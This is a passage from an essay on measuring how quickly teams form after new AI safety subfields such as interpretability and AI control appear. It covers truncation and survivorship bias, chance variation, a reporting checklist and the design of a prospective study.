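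A related bias can appear when an analyst starts with the teams that formed in a given year and looks back to when their subfields opened. If the number of new subfields is growing, recently opened ones are overrepresented in that sample, and the average lag looks too short. For example, if the true mean lag is 24 months and the number of new subfields doubles every two years, the teams that form in any one month have an average lag of only about 14 months. Grouping subfields by the year they opened avoids this bias, as long as the ones without teams stay in the sample.

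Truncation barely changes the average lag when lags are short compared with the time available to observe them. If the true mean were 3 months, the average observed in a 12-month window would be 2.8 months. Three years may therefore be long enough to observe control, which opened in December 2023, but an analyst can only know that lags are short by checking how many subfields from the same period still have no team.

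### Subfields are easiest to find once they have succeeded

Nobody knows how many subfields from that period have no team, because people mostly name and write histories of the ones that succeed. If somebody proposes a research direction in a blog post and two others try it for a few months before it goes nowhere, there is no workshop, job advert or history to find, and perhaps not even a settled name. Boxing might have looked like one of these failures in 2022, but after Redwood's paper it looks like the early history of AI control.

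Including failures changed how well Khanbayov and Kurban's rule for spotting topics about to surge appeared to work. The rule fitted all the successful topics they had drawn it from, but when they applied it to 223 topics, most of those it flagged did not go on to triple. Many of these, such as federated learning (training a model on data that stays on many separate devices), had been growing fast and then levelled off. The sample still leaves out the earliest failures, because it includes only topics with at least ten papers in 2022.

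The rule also missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because the keyword was too old to count as new. A study of "new subfields" could miss its oldest cases for the same reason.

Hindsight also affects opening dates, because people look hardest for the origins of subfields that have become important. Interpretability has had more time than control to attract historians, so its lag may be longer partly because people have searched more thoroughly for its early work.

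Selecting for success probably affects old and new subfields differently, because a subfield from 2018 has had eight years to start slowly and still succeed, while one from 2024 has had only two. If the effect were equal, the comparison could still be sound. A historian can also reasonably ask how long the successful subfields took, without claiming anything about the rest.

### What else changed between the cases

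Several other changes could have shortened later lags:

- Funding grew. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about two and a half times as much through its 2025 call as it awarded in the 2021 round.
- Model access matters more in some subfields than in others. ARC's evaluators needed OpenAI's permission to test GPT-4 before its release, whereas the Clarity team worked inside OpenAI. A lag in evaluations may therefore depend on when a developer opened its doors.
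- Skills carry over. Redwood's staff had already worked on adversarial training and interpretability when they turned to control, so nobody had to train them from scratch.
- Employers sometimes rename existing groups, which can make a lag look short when no response took place.

Economists have studied a similar pattern in industry. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between a new product's commercial launch and the arrival of competitors. It averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products from 1967 to 1986. They attribute the fall largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to growing markets. Faster entry alone is not evidence that competitors' managers had become quicker to spot an opportunity. Agarwal and Gort had data on 46 products,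 which was enough to start to separate the possible explanations.

A purely descriptive claim that a field has become faster doesn't need to adjust for money, access and skills, because these are how a field becomes faster, and adjusting for them would remove the change being measured. The adjustment is needed to credit the improvement to a particular cause, such as better coordination, or to predict that short lags will survive a fall in funding. Relabelling is a measurement error, so even a descriptive claim needs to correct for it.

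Comparing subfields that opened at about the same time would hold funding conditions roughly constant, and comparing one employer's response to different subfields would do the same for its hiring procedures. Neither comparison would rule out every alternative explanation, but both would be better than comparing OpenAI in 2018 with the British government in 2025.

### How much luck can explain

Even with no underlying change, the newer of two subfields will have the shorter lag half the time, and the lags of three subfields will get shorter from the oldest to the newest one time in six.

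A large difference is more impressive, though less than one might think. Bibinger gives the probability that one exponential wait ends before another as λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two rates. If both subfields have the same mean lag, it follows that the older one's lag will be at least r times the newer one's with probability

1 / (1 + r)

Interpretability's workshop came after a lag of 52 months, about 3.5 times the 15-month lag before control's conference. Luck alone would produce a ratio at least that large, in that direction, about 22% of the time. For that probability to fall to 5%, interpretability's lag would have to be 19 times control's.

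Real lags may vary less than exponential waits, which vary a great deal. If each lag consisted of four successive exponential stages of equal average length, such as getting the idea, finding money, hiring and organising an event, chance would produce the same ratio only about 5% of the time. So the evidence could be weak or fairly strong, depending on how much lags normally vary, and three subfields are too few to estimate that.

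Describing these particular subfields does not require statistical tests. More time passed between interpretability's first paper and its academic workshop than between control's first paper and its conference, and adding more cases would not change that. But "the field now responds faster" is a claim about a tendency, so it also implies something about the next subfield.

### Comparisons that hold up

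The order of events within one subfield is often clear even when the time between them is uncertain. OpenAI's Clarity team existed before *Zoom In* appeared, and finding an earlier blog post or counting more employers wouldn't change that. This order is enough to refute the idea that interpretability's first paper led somebody to create its first team.

Bounds on a lag are useful too, even when the records supply only one of them.

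A difference between subfields is only informative if it is larger than the uncertainty in their dates. When one lag is subtracted from another, their uncertainties add up. It is certain that the newer lag was shorter only when the shortest possible older lag is longer than the longest possible newer one. Counted from the first papers, the lag was 10 to 21 months for Anthropic's interpretability team and 4 to 16 months for the UK institute's control team. The difference is therefore between 10 − 16 = −6 and 21 − 4 = 17 months. The midpoints suggest that the UK institute was about five months quicker, but it may have been up to six months slower.

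### A reporting standard

Charniga and colleagues offer a checklist for reporting delays in epidemics, including the advice to give estimates both with and without a correction for truncation. A version for research subfields could be short:

1. Define the subfield, the opening event and the end point, and apply the same definitions to every case.
2. Give the earliest and latest possible date of each event, with its source, and report the whole range of the lag.
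3. State when observation ended, and list every subfield without a team with its lag as "at least" so many months.
4. Explain who chose the subfields, by what rule, and whether the outcomes were already known.
5. Estimate how many employers could have started a team, and give the share that had one after a fixed time.
6. Record whether each team consisted of new hires, transferred staff or a renamed group, and who paid for it.
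7. Repeat the comparison with at least one other marker, and publish the dates so that others can recalculate it.

The fifth item will be the hardest to meet, because nobody keeps a register of employers that might have started a team but didn't. A rough list with a stated rule for which employers to include would still be better than giving no number.

### A better study

A study could avoid most of these problems by starting with a list of subfields published before anyone knows which will succeed. Its organisers could take every topic named in funding calls, research surveys and workshop programmes during one year, remove those that already have dedicated teams, and freeze the list. Funders favour topics they know, so the list shouldn't come from funding calls alone. The organisers would also name the employers to watch and save copies of their staff pages and job adverts every three months.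 Regular copies would narrow the date intervals and preserve adverts that employers take down after filling the post.

Two coders would then date each event independently, as the planned medical study of anaemia trials will do for its starting dates. They should settle the opening dates before anyone looks for teams, so that they don't search for earlier origins because a subfield later succeeded. Where their intervals differ, a third person could examine the evidence, or the study could use an interval wide enough to cover both. The study should also publish how often the coders disagreed, since a marker that two careful people date differently is a poor basis for comparing subfields.

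To measure change, the organisers would need a second list from another period. They could use the 21 topics in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the research agendas in the 2023 Shallow Review, since both lists already exist and were written before the outcomes were known. Researchers could follow those topics from the date of each list, including any that have since disappeared, and compare them with a list frozen in 2027.

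The main obstacle is the number of subfields. For an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the average lag at the usual 5% significance level, a standard formula for comparing two equal groups of waits gives the number of teams that must form during the study:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 65

That is about 33 new subfields with teams in each period, probably more than AI safety has produced in its history. Counting each employer's response to each subfield separately would give more data points, but employers influence one another, so each point would add less information than an independent one. By the same formula, detecting a tenfold fall like the one Agarwal and Gort found would take only about six teams, though the formula is unreliable for samples that small.
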